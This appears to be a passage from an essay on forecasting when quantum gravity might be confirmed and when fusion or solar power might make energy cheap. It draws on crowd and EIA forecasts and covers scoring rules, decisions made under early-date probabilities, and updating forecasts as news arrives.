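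Some forecasts count from the arrival of AGI. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will quantum gravity be solved?* (2024), the median forecast from 36 people is 20%. The forecast on a companion question is 12% that fusion will supply over 10% of the world's energy by the same point. That looks high, because today's nuclear plants supply about 4%, according to Metaculus' *What percent of global primary energy will come from nuclear fission or fusion power*, and fusion would have to supply two and a half times as much. That could happen within five years of AGI only if AGI came late or factories changed radically.

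Crowd forecasts of energy prices have a short but decent record. The median for 2020 on Metaculus' *What will the cost of energy of utility-scale solar photovoltaics be* was 13% too high, and the Metaculus median for 2022 was 10% too high. Both actual costs fell between the forecasts' quartiles. These forecasters overestimated the cost of solar, as the professional modellers did, but by much less.

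The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects American households to pay more for electricity. It put the average price at 17.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and forecast 18.7 cents for 2027, before adjusting for inflation. Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026) finds that the household price projected for 2026 in the EIA's long-range outlook rose 12% from one edition to the next.

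### The chains for physics and energy

Numbers in this table that do not come from a published forecast are marked as illustrative. Dates in brackets are quartiles, and the waits start in December 2026.

| Milestone | Forecast | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Physics: inputs** | | |
| AI solves research-level calculations | Done in 2026 | Published results |
| Physicists know whether gravity is quantum | 16% by the end of 2030 | Manifold |
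| Someone writes down the correct theory of quantum gravity | 2, 5 or 20 years, equally likely | Illustrative |
| **Physics: output** | | |
| Experiments confirm that theory | 19% by the end of 2040, median 2079, 30% never | Illustrative |
| **Energy: inputs** | | |
| Fusion gain of 5 | July 2037 | Metaculus |
| 100-megawatt fusion plant in service | December 2042 (September 2034 – May 2057) | Metaculus |
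| First yearly profit at a private fusion company | July 2047 (June 2037 – December 2061) | Metaculus |
| Fusion supplies 0.1% of the world's energy | October 2051 (July 2041 – March 2063) | Metaculus |
| Fusion supplies over 10% | 2080, with 32% after 2100 | Metaculus' *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* |
| **Energy: outputs** | | |
| Levelised cost of solar power in 2030, in 2021 dollars | 1.85 cents per kilowatt-hour (1.31 – 2.72) | Metaculus' *What will the cost of energy of utility-scale solar photovoltaics be* (2020) |
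| Fusion power costs under $20 per megawatt-hour | 9% by the end of 2052, 60% never | Illustrative |
| American households pay half the 2025 price, after inflation | 5% by 2050 | Illustrative |

Even a 10% share of the world's energy counts as an input here, because fusion could reach it while charging today's prices.

The physics forecast uses the same arithmetic as the power-plant example. Confirmation takes 1, 4, 26, 48 or 99 years, the lags for five past predictions, from the positron to gravitational waves. Combining these with the three possible waits for a theory gives 15 totals, which share 70% of the probability. The other 30% is the chance that nobody ever confirms the theory. If an AI gave physicists the correct theory tomorrow, the chance of confirmation by the end of 2040 would rise from 19% to 28%, but the median would move only from 2079 to 2074.

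The forecast for cheap fusion assumes a wait of 8, 16 or 30 years for a 100-megawatt plant, roughly matching the three Metaculus dates. It then allows another 10, 25 or 50 years for the price to fall below $20 per megawatt-hour. It puts the chance of "never" at 60% because the first plant would have to be much cheaper than the published designs. Since that is more than half, the forecast has no median date. Readers who expect a small, mass-produced reactor would have reason to choose a lower figure.

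Cheap energy could also come from solar power. When several routes lead to the same output, each needs its own chain of milestones, and the output arrives when the first chain is complete. The solar forecast for 2030 is about $22 per megawatt-hour in 2025 dollars, slightly above the $20 mark. But the world average was $44 in 2025 and had stopped falling, so it would have to halve in five years to match the forecast.

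### Does a wide forecast say anything?

A forecaster who attaches probabilities to a 50-year interval makes claims that can lower their score. Someone who spreads the probability of a discovery evenly over the next 50 years gives it a 10% chance of happening in the first five. That contradicts both a company head who is nearly certain it will happen in that time and a sceptic who rules it out. Critics can fairly complain that a forecaster who chose a wide interval just to avoid being wrong has predicted nothing.

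The logarithmic score makes the comparison exact. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the year in which the event happens, so scores closer to zero are better. Suppose one forecaster puts 90% on a five-year window and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 45 years, while another gives each of the 50 years 2%.

| Forecast | If the event falls in the window | If it falls in another year |
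|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 18% for that year, score −1.71 | 0.22% for that year, score −6.11 |
| Even | 2% for that year, score −3.91 | 2% for that year, score −3.91 |

Inside the window, the narrow forecast gave the right year nine times as much probability as the even one. Outside, it gave a ninth as much. The gain and the loss are therefore the same size, ln 9, or about 2.2. If *h* is the chance that the event falls in the window, the narrow forecast's average advantage is

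$$h \ln 9 - (1-h)\ln 9 = (2h-1)\ln 9$$

which is positive only if *h* is more than one half. Long-range forecasters have rarely been that good. Mullins's forecasters managed 36%, with a tolerance that was always wider than five years. At a hit rate of 36%, the narrow forecast averages −4.53 and the even one −3.91.

A forecaster who knew about the 36% could beat the even forecast by putting exactly that much probability on the window, for an average score of −3.67. The score therefore rewards forecasters for being as precise as their evidence allows.

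Under a logarithmic score, a forecast that gives zero probability to what actually happens scores minus infinity. The illustrative fusion chain gives zero probability to cheap fusion before 2044, because its shortest total is 18 years. Anyone entering it in a contest should move a percent or two to the earlier years and include a "later or never" category, so that the forecast can still be scored if cheap fusion doesn't arrive.

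### Acting on an early 10% chance

Some decisions depend on the probability a forecast gives to early dates and hardly at all on its median. Suppose a utility is about to build a gas plant with a 30-year loan. If electricity became very cheap within 15 years, the plant would have to close and the company would lose $900 million. Its lenders offer to take over that risk for $40 million. If the chance of such an early fall in prices is 10%, the expected loss is $90 million, so the utility should accept. It should accept at any chance above 4.4%, even if the median date for cheap electricity is 2080.

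The same 10% chance would not justify cancelling the plant. Suppose the utility cancelled it and had to buy $400 million of expensive power from neighbours if cheap electricity failed to arrive. The expected cost would be $360 million, four times the expected saving. Without the 10% figure, the utility might turn down the insurance after hearing "probably not before 2080" or cancel the plant after hearing "possibly by 2041".

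If the lenders would make the same offer in five years, the company could wait to see how fusion and solar develop before deciding.

### Which news should move which part

A forecast made of lags is easy to update because each piece of news concerns a particular lag. In the power-plant example, suppose the prototype works after three years. The possible totals are then 6, 13 and 33 years, and the median drops from 33 to 13. A long period without news is also evidence and should change the forecast. If ten years pass without a prototype, the research lag must be 30 years, and the median rises to 40.

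The early edge depends on the fastest route, so it should respond most to news about steps that are due soon. The median depends mainly on the longest lag, and the late tail on whether the final step can happen at all:

| Observation | Early edge | Median | Late tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI model solves harder physics calculations | Earlier | Barely moves | No change |
| An experiment finds that gravity can entangle two masses | Earlier | Somewhat earlier | "Never" becomes less likely |
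| Helion has made no net electricity by 2030 | Later | Slightly later | Barely moves |
| Fusion costs fall 20% with each doubling | Barely moves | Earlier | "Never" becomes much less likely |
| No affordable wall material survives the neutrons | Later | Later | "Never" becomes much more likely |

A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that would follow each possible test result, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose a forecaster gives fusion power a 20% chance by 2040 and thinks SPARC has a 60% chance of passing a gain of 1 on schedule. If success would raise the 20% to 24%, failure must lower it to 14%, because 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14 = 20. A forecaster who plans to move to 24% on success and stay at 20% on failure has set today's forecast too low. Writing both numbers down before the test also makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

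Real forecasts sometimes widen as they move later. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016) had a median of October 2040. The median was November 2041 by the following July, according to a later copy on Metaculus, and December 2042 by October 2025. Over those roughly ten months, the lower quartile moved 13 months later, the median 26 and the upper quartile 47. The forecasters kept much of their hope for an early plant but became far less sure that a late one would arrive by the 2050s.

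Fusion companies' forecasts moved much less. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of 56 firms expect the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. In 2021, just over two-thirds of 35 firms expected fusion power on the grid in that decade. Physics World calls this growing confidence, though the share rose by a few percentage points and the group of firms is larger. More interestingly, the companies didn't push the date back over those five years.

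### Stating the conditions

Money and policy can change a forecast more than any experiment, so the forecaster should state their assumptions about both. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) is a good example, with eleven cases that each have named assumptions. The baseline assumes economic growth of 1.7% a year, and another case assumes zero-carbon power will be about 40% cheaper by 2050 than in the baseline. The main cases all assume that the laws in place in December 2025 will stay the same.

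Stated assumptions also make revisions easier to follow. The EIA's September 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* reported that Texas had paused new grid connections for data centres, and it cut the 2027 forecast of electricity sales in the surrounding region by 4.7% from the previous month's forecast. A reader who expected the pause to end quickly could add some of that demand back to the forecast.

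But EIA says that its alternative policy cases imply nothing about how likely those policies are. To get a single overall number, someone has to put a probability on each condition. Suppose that a fusion plant has a 40% chance by 2040 if governments double their funding and a 15% chance if they don't, and that the chance of doubling is 25%. The overall chance is

$$0.25 \times 40\% + 0.75 \times 15\% \approx 21\%$$

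A slowdown in AI development works the same way, and it mostly affects the lags that consist of thinking. In the physics chain, a five-year pause in AI could delay the discovery of the right theory, but it would barely change the time needed to build a detector. It might have almost no effect on a fusion plant already under construction.

Conditions need resolution criteria as much as events do. "If funding continues" is too loose, while "if public and private spending on fusion stays above $5 billion a year until 2035" can be checked. "No slowdown in AI" might become "no government or leading company halts the training of its largest models for more than six months". Forecasters need to set these conditions in advance, because adding one after the deadline is making an excuse. Each condition also makes the forecast less likely to be tested, since nobody can score it if the condition fails.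 With three independent conditions that are each 70% likely, the forecast can be tested only about a third of the time.
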